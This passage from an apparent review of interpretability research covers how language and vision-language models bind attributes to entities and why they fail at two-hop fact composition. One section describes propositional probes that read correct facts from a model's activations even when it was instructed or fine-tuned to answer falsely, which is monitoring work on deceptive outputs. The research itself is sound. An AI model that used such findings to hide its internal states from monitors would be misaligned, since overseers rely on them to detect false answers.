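| Simpler probe | 54% | 3% | 10% |
| Class average | 78% | 36% | 75% |

The most accurate probe was the worst at steering the model. In Qwen2.5-VL, steering with a probe that was 99.9% accurate never succeeded, while steering with one that was 88% accurate succeeded more than half the time. A researcher who relied on the first probe could have concluded that the model doesn't use a direction for "red square".

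Savietto and colleagues suggest that probes learn shortcuts that separate the classes without capturing how the model represents them. For example, suppose a red square adds (3, 1) to the activation vector, but the first entry also varies widely for unrelated reasons. A probe can do well by reading only the second entry, so its direction is (0, 1). Steering along that direction replaces the 1 and leaves the 3 in place. The class average points along (3, 1), so steering with it replaces both. The probe may therefore have failed partly because steering with it changed too little, and a larger change might have worked better.

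The cleaned-up probe did better than class averages in InternVL2.5. For single colours in photographs, class averages worked 85–96% of the time in all three models, for instance making a model describe a red flower as blue. They worked at most 26% of the time for shapes in photographs.

The steering test also leaves out the objects that matter most for binding, those that share a feature with A or B, because Savietto and colleagues chose a C that shares none. If a red circle's vector overlaps with a red square's, removing the "red square" direction from every patch will also alter the red circle's vector. A stricter test would check whether the model still represents the circle as red after the removal.

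### One object at a time

People overcome crowding by attending to objects in turn. Some vision-language models can do something similar by writing down the coordinates of each object before they answer. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied how this works in Molmo-7B, an open model already trained to point this way.

Each time Molmo wrote an object's coordinates, its attention was concentrated on that object, although its training had rewarded only the text. Attention matched the object most closely in layer 19. To test whether attention determined the coordinates, the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another. This made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates. The effect was again strongest in layer 19, where it came from a small group of attention heads that the researchers call search heads.

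Swapping the patterns also showed that Molmo keeps some record of its progress. When the researchers swapped in the pattern for an object later in the list, Molmo continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they swapped in an earlier one, it carried on with the objects it had yet to count instead of starting again from that point. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Blocking a few of them from attending to the image greatly reduced its accuracy, while blocking random heads had little effect.

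The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the same 2,000 search scenes, each with 50 objects and at most one target. One version learned to answer immediately, and the other to list the coordinates, shape and colour of each object until it found the target. With a single target, both were almost perfect, even for combinations of colour and letter that had never been targets in training. Only the version that listed objects remained accurate when there were more targets, although this should make the task easier.

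Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the immediate version had learned a statistical shortcut instead of learning to search. It might, for example, have checked for one object unlike all the others, which stops working when there are ten targets. This reading is plausible, but it makes the result weaker evidence about binding, because the failure appeared where the test scenes differed from the training scenes, not where there was more overlap.

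The counting results also need careful interpretation. After training on scenes of up to 10 objects, the version that pointed could count 11 to 15 objects, while the immediate version's accuracy fell to zero. But the immediate version had never had to give an answer above 10 during training, and counting every object does not require knowing which colour goes with which shape.

Variants of the training give better evidence that pointing itself matters. In different variants, the model listed the shapes and colours without coordinates, gave the coordinates only after each description, or wrote a row of dots before the answer. None worked as well as giving the coordinates first, so the benefit does not come only from writing more text or practising naming features. Training to point also shifted Qwen2.5-VL's attention from the distractors to the target.

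A cruder method needs no training. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the resulting rows and told the model to scan them in order. They scored visual search by the harmonic mean of accuracy on images with and without the target, which is zero for a model that always answers "no". On two-dimensional scenes of 20 to 50 objects, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.34 to 0.66. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step, without the lines, helped less.

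The gains varied by task. Dividing the image into columns helped GPT-4o with search about as much as dividing it into rows did, but it didn't help with counting. Removing the row numbers took away most of the improvement in counting. On photographs, GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose only from 30% to 36%, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell slightly. These are older models, and newer ones may benefit less.

### Does this repair the representation?

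Pointing could help by making the objects' vectors overlap less, or by letting the model read them separately so that the overlap causes fewer errors. The evidence favours the second explanation.

The lines and row numbers improved accuracy without changing the model's weights, so the model still used the same mechanisms to encode red and square. In Molmo, the measurable effect of pointing was on where the model attended. If the encoders in vision-language models resemble DINOv2, whose spatial tokens kept nearly all the pairings, they may need little repair. The errors would then arise when the language component processes many objects at once.

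Izadi and colleagues explain their results differently, arguing that step-by-step reasoning in text cannot repair an image representation that has already pooled the objects together. That would be true if the image were represented by a single summary vector, but when each patch has its own vector, written reasoning can help if it directs attention back to one patch at a time, as coordinates do.

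It is still unclear whether training repaired the representation or only taught the model to avoid the problem, because Haputhanthri and colleagues adjusted all of Qwen2.5-VL's weights, which could have changed its image vectors too. One test would be to ask the model trained to point for an immediate answer and measure the overlap between its object vectors again. If training repaired the representation, the overlap should have shrunk and the immediate answers should be better than before training. Otherwise, the errors should return as soon as the model stops pointing.

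Avoiding the problem is still useful, but it has drawbacks that fixing it would not. The model has to write a line for every object it checks, so a scene of 50 objects can take 50 times as long as a scene of one. It also has to separate the objects by location, which is harder when one partly hides another. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained their models on automatically generated lists of coordinates, which they consider impractical for a wide range of tasks. They suggest that models might learn when to look at objects one by one through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without prescribing the steps.

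## How do models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity?

Models that point to objects keep them apart by location, but in text, words that belong together stand at different positions. Given "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome.", a language model needs some record that Paris goes with Alice. It could mark both words with the same arbitrary tag. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence that several open language models do this, and they called the tags binding IDs.

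### Matching tags

On this account, the model adds one tag to its activation vectors for "Alice" and "Paris" as it reads, and another to those for "Bob" and "Rome". The tags do not depend on the particular names or cities. When someone asks where Alice lives, the model looks up Alice's tag, finds the city with the matching tag and answers "Paris". For pair number k,

name vector = f(name) + b(k)

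city vector = g(city) + c(k)

where f and g give the vector for the word itself, and b(k) and c(k) are the tags. The two tags of a pair can be different vectors, as long as later layers can match them.

The difference between two tags is easier to estimate than either tag alone. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors for the second place mentioned over 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first. Because the places vary from text to text, their contributions cancel out, leaving the difference between the tags, Δ = c(2) − c(1). Adding Δ to the vector for "Paris" and subtracting it from the vector for "Rome" should swap the cities' tags without changing the cities. If the model uses matching tags to link people to cities, it should now answer that Alice lives in Rome.

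Other ways of recording the pairing predict different answers. The model might pair each name with the nearest city, or it might store the name itself in the city's vector. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the question "Where does Alice live?". (Feng and Steinhardt's texts named countries and their questions asked for the capitals, but the logic is the same.)

| Intervention | Matching tags | Nearest city | Name stored with the city | What happened |
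|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the vector for "Paris" with the one for "Oslo" from "Carol lives in Oslo. Dan lives in Cairo." | Oslo | Oslo | No clear answer, since Oslo belongs to Carol | Oslo |
| Exchange the position codes of "Alice" and "Bob" | Paris | Rome | Paris | Paris |
| Exchange the tags of "Paris" and "Rome" | Rome | Paris | Paris | Rome |
| Exchange the tags of both cities and both names | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |

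Only the hypothesis that the model matches names to places by their tags predicts every result. After swapping the places' tags, LLaMA-30B chose the original answer over the other one at most 3% of the time. If the swap had only damaged the vectors, the model would have guessed and chosen the original answer about half the time. Swapping the names' tags as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

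The tags also seem to be general-purpose. In texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). They then added tags from other tasks. Tags from questions about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the original task. Every sufficiently large model they tested used such tags, and the interventions worked better in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the model used another mechanism, which they call direct binding.

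Feng and Steinhardt also found that combinations of tags often worked as tags themselves. But when they gave two pairs similar tags, accuracy fell to about 50%, which shows that tags can be too similar to keep two pairs apart.

### Tags that encode order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tag largely encodes an entity's place in a list. Their texts described the contents of seven boxes, beginning, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". They collected the vectors for the box named in the question and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction followed the order in which the boxes appeared. Moving the vector for Box Z one step along it changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it two steps changed the answer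 to "map", the third item.

Each step did not always move the answer one place down the list. Three steps gave "map" again, and four gave "string", skipping the coat in fourth place. Dai and colleagues explain this by describing the direction as a continuous scale on which each place in the list covers a range of values. If so, adjacent items in the list should be the easiest to confuse.

An order tag is compatible with the finding that exchanging position codes made no difference, because order is distinct from position. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of the text moves every box to a later position, but the first box is still first. A model can also store the order in its vectors as it processes the text, and changing the position codes afterwards would not alter the stored order.

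Tagging each entity and its attributes with a single number doesn't distinguish between attributes of the same entity. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Jose's tag would match both Austin and Berlin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that the vector for each attribute encodes two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. The attributes form a grid when plotted along the two corresponding directions, with Berlin in the cell for the second person (Jose) and the second relation (where he lives).

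The researchers tested whether the model uses the grid by moving attribute vectors across it. The model's score for the answer "Berlin" was highest when its vector was in its own cell, and fell smoothly as the vector moved away. Larger disturbances along the grid's directions reduced accuracy significantly, while disturbances along random directions had little or no effect.

The grid encodes more than order, since relations with similar meanings, such as working as a coach and serving as an editor, also had similar positions on it. If similar tags are hard to tell apart, a model should confuse a person's two jobs with each other more often than it confuses a job they have with one they hate, which would be easy to test.

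### What happens in longer lists

Order works well as a tag for two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports experiments on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of 20 groups of entities, and finds that the models then also rely on two other signals. The researchers separated the signals by transplanting an activation vector from one text into another. Here is an example of the design:

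First text: Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome, Carol lives in Oslo, Dan lives in Cairo. Where does Dan live?

Second text: Bob lives in Paris, Alice lives in Oslo, Carol lives in Rome, Dan lives in Cairo. Where does Alice live?

The correct answers are Cairo and Oslo. Just before the model retrieves its answer to the first question, the researchers replace the vector at the last position with the one from the second text. The new answer depends on what that vector encodes.

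| What the transplanted vector encodes | Answer to the first question |
|---|---|
| The place in the list (second) | Rome |
| The name in the question (Alice) | Paris |
| A pointer to the answer (Oslo) | Oslo |
| None of these | Cairo |

The researchers call the first three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, the positional signal controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the position it indicated, so the signal seems to be present but imprecise there.

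Language models need a pointer because each token can attend only to earlier tokens. If "Alice" comes before "Paris", the vector for "Paris" can store "Alice", but the vector for "Alice" cannot store "Paris". A model can therefore answer "Where does Alice live?" by looking for a city that has "Alice" stored with it. It can't answer "Who lives in Paris?" this way, so it has to obtain a pointer to "Alice" and follow it. Accordingly, the models relied more on the lexical signal when the answer came last in its group, and more on the reflexive signal when it came first.

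A pointer to "Oslo" is easy to mistake for the answer "Oslo" itself. To distinguish them, the researchers transplanted vectors into the first text from other texts whose answers did not appear in it. The model did not give the missing answer, as expected if the vector held a pointer to a word that wasn't there. When they repeated the transplant one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model gave that answer.

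The researchers combined the signals in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = positional curve centred on the indicated place + lexical bonus if i is the named group + reflexive bonus if i is the group pointed to

The positional curve is bell-shaped, and its width depends on the place in the list. The formula's predicted probabilities were about 95% similar to the model's, on a scale where identical distributions score 100%. A formula that put all the probability on the place indicated by the positional signal scored 44%, below the 50% scored by giving every group the same probability. This comparison exaggerates how badly the positional account fails in ordinary use, because the transplants deliberately made the three signals disagree. In an undisturbed text, all three normally indicate the correct group.

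The formula is more useful for predicting which errors a model will make. As an invented example, suppose the answer is in group 10 of 20, and the positional curve has a height of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 groups. Converting the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential weighting gives group 10 a 25% chance of being chosen. A lexical bonus of 4 raises this to 95%. With a bonus of 2, the chance is 71%, and almost half of the errors fall on groups 9 and 11. A model could therefore read every name and city correctly and still assign Alice the city from a neighbouring group.

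Long texts may weaken the lexical signal. When the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences between the groups, Gemma-2-2B relied less on the lexical signal and more on the positional one, which also became less precise. With 10,000 words or word fragments of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from transplanting vectors, not from tracing the models' ordinary mistakes.

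Similar errors occur when models act on a user's behalf. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested models that could send emails, delete documents and reschedule events. The models never chose the wrong tool, but they sometimes used the right one on the wrong entity, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. A lexical signal is little help here, since both people have the same name. But some of the requests were ambiguous, and a model that picks one of several equally suitable documents has failed to ask for clarification rather than mixed up its tags.

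### What kind of training produces tags

To find out why language models develop tags without being designed to use them, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Each input contained two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then repeated one of the entities. The network had to output that entity's attribute. For example, the correct output for "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The real inputs used arbitrary symbols in new pairings, so a network could not memorize the answers.

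Li and Webb then changed the vector at the last position. If the question was about the first entity, they subtracted the average vector for such questions and added the average for questions about the second. Networks trained with only five symbols switched to the other entity's attribute 23% of the time, while those trained with larger vocabularies nearly always did. The rate also fell from 100% to 44% when each symbol served only as an entity or only as an attribute in training.

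The variety of the training data thus mattered a great deal, but the architecture didn't seem to. A multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, switched its answer 100% of the time, just like the transformer. But the two may not have learned the same mechanism. A network that only records whether the question matches the first or the second entity would also pass the test, even if it attached no tags to the attributes. Li and Webb also traced the transformer's lookup through individual attention heads, but they acknowledge that it is still unknown how a multilayer perceptron carries out the computation.

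A related experiment shows that correct answers are not evidence of such a mechanism. Networks had to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. When networks trained with 100 symbols reached 95% accuracy, exchanging their internal codes for the two patterns changed the answer only 5% of the time. They had apparently found a statistical shortcut that worked on the training distribution. Much longer training eventually replaced it with a mechanism that responded to the exchange. Training on ten patterns instead of two had a similar effect from the start, with the exchange changing the answer 95% of the time rather than 5%. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, whose training is much more varied and has several stages.

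### Locations as tags in images

Assouel and colleagues found that the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B tags objects in an image by their location. They gave the model an image and a caption that described all but one of the objects, and had it complete the caption. In the middle layers, the vector at the last token mainly encoded the missing object's location. A few layers later, it mainly encoded the object's colour and shape. The model apparently locates the object before retrieving its features.

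They confirmed this by copying the output of individual attention heads from one case into another. In the first case, the image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption reads "This is an image with a red square and a". The next word should be "blue". In the second case, the caption is the same but the objects have swapped places, so the next word should still be "blue", but the blue circle is now on the left. When a head's output is copied from the second case into the first, the answer should stay "blue" if that output represents the blue circle, but change to "red" if it represents the object on the left. Copying the outputs of a group of heads, mostly in layers 18–21, shifted the model towards "red". Other heads, mostly in layers 21–27, then used the location to retrieve the object's features.

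The researchers also swapped two objects' location tags, much as Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags of two places. Using images of four objects, they estimated the average difference between the attention keys at two locations, then added it to one object's keys and subtracted it from the other's. When asked for the colour of one shape, the model then gave the other object's colour 93–99% of the time. The swap worked in the layers that retrieve features, but much less well in earlier layers.

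These tags were less distinct when objects shared colours or shapes, and the model also made more errors in those cases. To test whether less distinct tags cause errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced the vector at the last position with an average from images that had more varied objects and the missing object in the same place. The table shows how often the model then completed the caption correctly.

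| Objects in the image | Varied objects | Objects with shared features | Shared features, after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement removed about half of the extra errors. But it also gave the model the correct location, which would probably help with any image where the model represented the location poorly. The result is therefore good evidence that many errors arise before the model retrieves the colour and shape, but weaker evidence that shared features caused the damage to the location tags. Some of the errors may not be binding errors, because the model also has to keep track of which objects the caption has already described.

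Assouel and colleagues say it is unclear why shared features weaken the tags. The problem may start at an earlier stage they identified, in which the model locates each object in the caption by comparing its features with the image. When objects share features, the model could match the wrong one, or several at once.

Their study covers only one model, but other work has produced similar findings. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* that vision-language models add location codes to their vectors for words, and that video models use similar codes for time. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* traces the location signal mainly to the image encoder and secondarily to the language component. Strengthening the signal corrected binding errors in photographs.

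### Reading whole statements from a model

If tags show which words belong together, researchers can use them to read complete statements from a model's activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method for doing this. Ordinary probes first identify which vectors represent which words, such as "Alice" and "Paris". A binding measure then scores how well each name matches each city, and the method pairs each city with the highest-scoring name to produce statements such as "Alice lives in Paris". The method does not need a separate probe for every possible statement. Training that many probes would be impractical for large vocabularies.

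The difficult step is finding the binding measure. Feng and colleagues started with a text about two people and moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess and was right 50% of the time. They then considered small changes that made the pairs distinct again, adding x to Alice's vector and subtracting it from Bob's, and adding y to the vector for Paris and subtracting it from the one for Rome. Changing only the names or only the cities does not help, because there is nothing to match. If both change in matching directions, accuracy rises. If x and y are single numbers, the probability of a correct answer is approximately

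F(x, y) = 0.5 + hxy

where h measures how strongly the two changes match. It is the mixed second derivative of F. For real activation vectors, h becomes a large matrix with an entry for each pair of dimensions. The researchers extracted its 50 most important directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, and exchanged only that part of two names' vectors. The model then exchanged the people's attributes, even in texts about three people, although they had found the directions using texts about two.

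The tests used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, six statements in all. The researchers built the probes using simple template sentences and tested them on new sentences of that type, on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories. The table shows the percentage of texts for which all six statements were right.

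| Texts | Asking the model | Reading its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 97% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 40% | 26% |
| Template sentences, after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish translations, after the same instruction | 6% | 24% |
| Spanish translations, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0% | 9% |

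Misread parts explain much of the lower score on stories. The part probes got the names right in 99% of the stories, the foods in 85%, the countries in 92% and the occupations in 88%. If these errors were independent, every part would be right in about 68% of the stories. In the worst case, where no two kinds of error occur in the same story, every part would be right in 64%. The full statements were right in only 55%, so in at least 9% of the stories the method read all the parts correctly but paired some of them wrongly. The scores alone do not show whether the model had the pairing wrong or the binding measure misread it.

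With three people, the measure also did not clearly separate the second from the third. The method works only with fixed lists of 14 to 60 possible names, countries, foods and occupations.

### When the statement is right but the answer is wrong

When told to give opposite answers, the model almost never gave six correct answers, but the statements in its activations were as accurate as before. The model had represented the text correctly and the error arose later, as in the unused arrangement described earlier. Training the model on more examples of who lives where would be the wrong remedy for such an error.

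The model trained to give wrong answers is a less clear case. When asked for the facts, it never produced a correct statement. Probes still recovered mostly correct statements from its activations, but their average overlap with the true statements was 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match), down from 0.78 before the training. Either the training slightly damaged the model's record of the text, or it changed the activations so that the probes fitted them less well.

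In both cases, the researchers deliberately caused the wrong answers. A model that follows an instruction to answer the opposite has not misread the text, so its intact record of the text is unsurprising. Errors that arise without such interference could have a different cause.

The test of gender bias examines something closer to an ordinary error. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada. The person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female, so the CEO is female. Both the model's answers and the binding measure were less accurate for texts like this one than for texts that fitted the stereotype, but the gap was much smaller for the binding measure. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both which gender the model binds to the CEO and how the model uses that binding when it answers.

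Later results leave some doubt about the first stage. Dai and colleagues (2026) used the grid of entity and relation numbers on the same kind of text and identified the right person 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it did not. The bias found earlier may therefore have come from the binding measure rather than the model. The comparison is not conclusive, because Feng and colleagues studied Tulu-2-13B, while the main grid experiments used two newer models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

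Most of this research uses texts in which facts don't change once stated. If a text says that someone moves the coffee from Box Z to Box M, the model has to either update its record or work out the current contents when asked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes to read the contents of all the boxes from the last token position in Llama-3.1-70B and found no consistent record of them. The model might instead keep information about each move at the point where the text describes it, and combine this information only when a question requires it.

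## Can a language model know each fact and still fail to combine them?

The tags described so far link facts that appear together in a text, but many questions require a model to combine facts it learned in training. Suppose a model answers "George Orwell" when asked who wrote *1984*, and "1903" when asked when George Orwell was born. It may still give the wrong year when asked when the author of *1984* was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two steps, from the book to its author and from the author to his birth year. Orwell is the intermediate answer, which the question never names.

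### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked models of the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and the models often failed even when they could answer both halves. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose halves it answers correctly. If a model answers both halves of 80 questions correctly but gets only 48 of the full questions right, the gap is 32/80, or 40%.

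These failures are compositional errors only if the model knows both facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore tests the model on the facts and on the sub-questions that make up the full question, and counts only the failures where the model passed both tests.

The gap persists in newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author. It fell from 72% in a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in one with 405 billion, but most of the improvement came at the smaller sizes, and there was none between 70 and 405 billion. The gap was smaller in models that write out their reasoning before answering. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini.

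Part of this gap probably arises because the prompts didn't state the task. Each prompt contained ten pairs, such as a book title and a year, followed by a new title. The model had to infer that the year was the author's birth year rather than, say, the year of publication. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction that stated the task, the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters came much closer to closing it.

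In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models complete questions, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and required them to answer immediately.

| Model, answering immediately | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately, but with written reasoning it got 96.8% of all the questions right. It also answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, so missing facts can explain less than one percentage point of its errors on two-hop questions. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its scores at a little under 10%.)

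The failures therefore concern how well a model can combine facts before it writes anything. Written reasoning is a good remedy for most uses, but the model has to detect when a question needs it.

### Missing, late, unused or skipped

At least four things could happen to the intermediate answer when a model gets Orwell's birth year wrong.

| Case | What happens | What a researcher should find inside the model |
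|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model never retrieves Orwell | No trace of Orwell |
| Late | It retrieves Orwell after the layers that could look up his birth year | Orwell, but only in later layers |
| Unused | It retrieves Orwell in time, but later layers do not use him | Orwell in early layers |
| Skipped | It goes straight from *1984* to a year | No trace of Orwell, even when the answer is right |

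A model can skip the intermediate and still answer correctly if the training data often mentioned *1984* and 1903 together. This direct association makes the model look better at combining facts than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

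Invented facts are a stricter safeguard because no earlier text can have linked them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained further on invented facts could combine one with a real fact, but not with another invented fact. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model trained on invented biographies answered 97% of single-hop questions correctly but almost none of the two-hop questions. Models can therefore combine facts without shortcuts, but this ability depends heavily on how they learned the facts.

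### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the intermediate answer in six open models. They built 82,020 questions of the form "The birth year of the author of *1984* is", and removed those that a model could answer from a fragment such as "The birth year of *1984* is". They then compared questions the model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

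To find out what a vector encoded, the researchers copied it into a different prompt that listed names followed by short descriptions, putting it where the next name belonged. If the model then described George Orwell, they concluded that the vector encoded him. They ran this test at every layer on the vector at the last word of the first hop, here "*1984*".

They also tried a repair they call back-patching. They took the vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. This gives the model a second pass through layers it has already used. The last column of the table shows how often at least one choice of layers produced the right answer when they did this at the final word of the question.

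| Model | Intermediate found when the answer was right | Intermediate found when it was wrong | Average layer when right | Average layer when wrong | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
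| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

In most of these models, the intermediate answer was present almost as often in failures as in successes, so its absence does not explain most of the failures. Biran and colleagues favour the explanation that the model retrieves the intermediate answer too late. The knowledge needed for the second hop may be stored in early layers, which the model has already passed by the time it retrieves Orwell.

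The average layers at which the intermediate appeared support this only weakly. They were later for failures in four of the six models, by at most three layers, and slightly earlier in the other two. Back-patching is better evidence because it is a causal intervention, but its criterion for success is generous. One successful pair of a later and an earlier layer is enough, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If the right answer was already the model's second choice, some of these patches might bring it to the top without supplying a missing step. The researchers present the figures as the method's potential, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

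Some failures may happen even later. When the model answered wrongly, the researchers could still decode the correct final answer from the last word of the question in 33–65% of cases. Either the model found the right year but failed to output it, or the decoding prompt, which runs the same model again, completed the second hop itself. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that earlier work found that higher layers often do not use a correctly retrieved intermediate answer.

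A model might also fail to use an intermediate answer because it is represented in the wrong form. The vector for "Orwell" as the answer to one question may differ from the vector for "Orwell" as the subject of another. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) addresses this possibility by adding a training task on the intermediate entities alone, which is meant to connect the two hops.

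### Why chaining is harder than adding

Greenblatt's results suggest that whether the steps must be done in sequence matters more than the number of facts. Asked for the sum of two facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time. Asked to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, it was right 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the same two tasks was 89% and 36%. A model can retrieve two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. We would expect this drop in accuracy if too few layers that can do the lookup remain after the model computes the sum.

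When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. So the model can follow a chain of facts, but it has difficulty retrieving one fact from its weights and then using it to retrieve another.

But depth can't be the whole explanation. Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy from 46% to 60%. This filler gives the model more positions to compute at, but no more layers. If the model first represents Orwell in layer 25, layer 10 still can't use that information at any position. The extra positions may give the model more chances to complete a lookup that sometimes fails. Written reasoning does remove the limit on depth, because once the model writes "George Orwell", the name enters the first layer as part of the text.

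### Two routes to a correct answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick examined mainly the questions that a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters got right. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector at an earlier layer to see which words that vector already favours. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared first and the Spanish word later. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. Across individual questions, 82% showed either a strong trace of the intermediate answer, such as the director's name, or almost none.

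The route was only weakly related to accuracy. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, the intermediate result seemed weaker when the model failed, but within individual tasks it was often clearly present in failures too. They attribute the pooled difference to the mix of tasks.

A better predictor of the model's route was how easily one fixed step could lead from question to answer. For each task, the researchers looked for a single vector that could be added to the model's input vector (for a film, say) to give its output vector for the answer (the year), much as adding "woman" minus "man" to "king" gives "queen". The better one vector worked for the whole task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate (r² = 0.65 across 12 tasks). This suggests that training gives some combinations a direct mapping, though a correlation across 12 tasks can't establish it.

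The logit lens can miss an intermediate that the model stores in another form, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also intervened on the model's internal vectors. While the model was translating the opposite of one word into German, they copied the vector in which that opposite was most visible. They then inserted this vector while the model was translating the opposite of another word into Spanish. The model's original answer became much less likely, and the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite became somewhat more likely. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies and their products.

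A model can use both an intermediate fact and a direct association to produce a single answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas, which promoted the answer "Austin", and the researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This change is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate fact, but only for a question it answered correctly.

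### Why noise makes overlap risky

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes instead that a model fails to combine two facts when their vectors overlap too much, and that researchers can therefore predict failures from the vectors alone.

Overlap does not have to cause errors. In compressed sensing theory, a good decoder can recover the strengths of features exactly if few enough are active, even when the network stores them in superposition. But exact recovery requires a noiseless activation vector.

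Suppose two features both have strength 1, and noise of length 0.2 pushes the activation vector from the second direction towards the first. If the directions are perpendicular, even an ideal decoder will read the strengths as 1.14 and 0.86. If their cosine is 0.95, it will read 1.63 and 0.37. The error is larger because when the directions are close together, a small shift in the vector corresponds to a large change in the strengths.

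The largest cosine between any two of a model's features, ignoring signs, is called its coherence. It sets a limit on the worst case, but most of those features have nothing to do with Orwell. Lu and colleagues therefore consider only the features that matter for a given combination of concepts C. They call this set S(C) and define compositional interference as

CI(C) = maxᵢ (1/|S(C)|) Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

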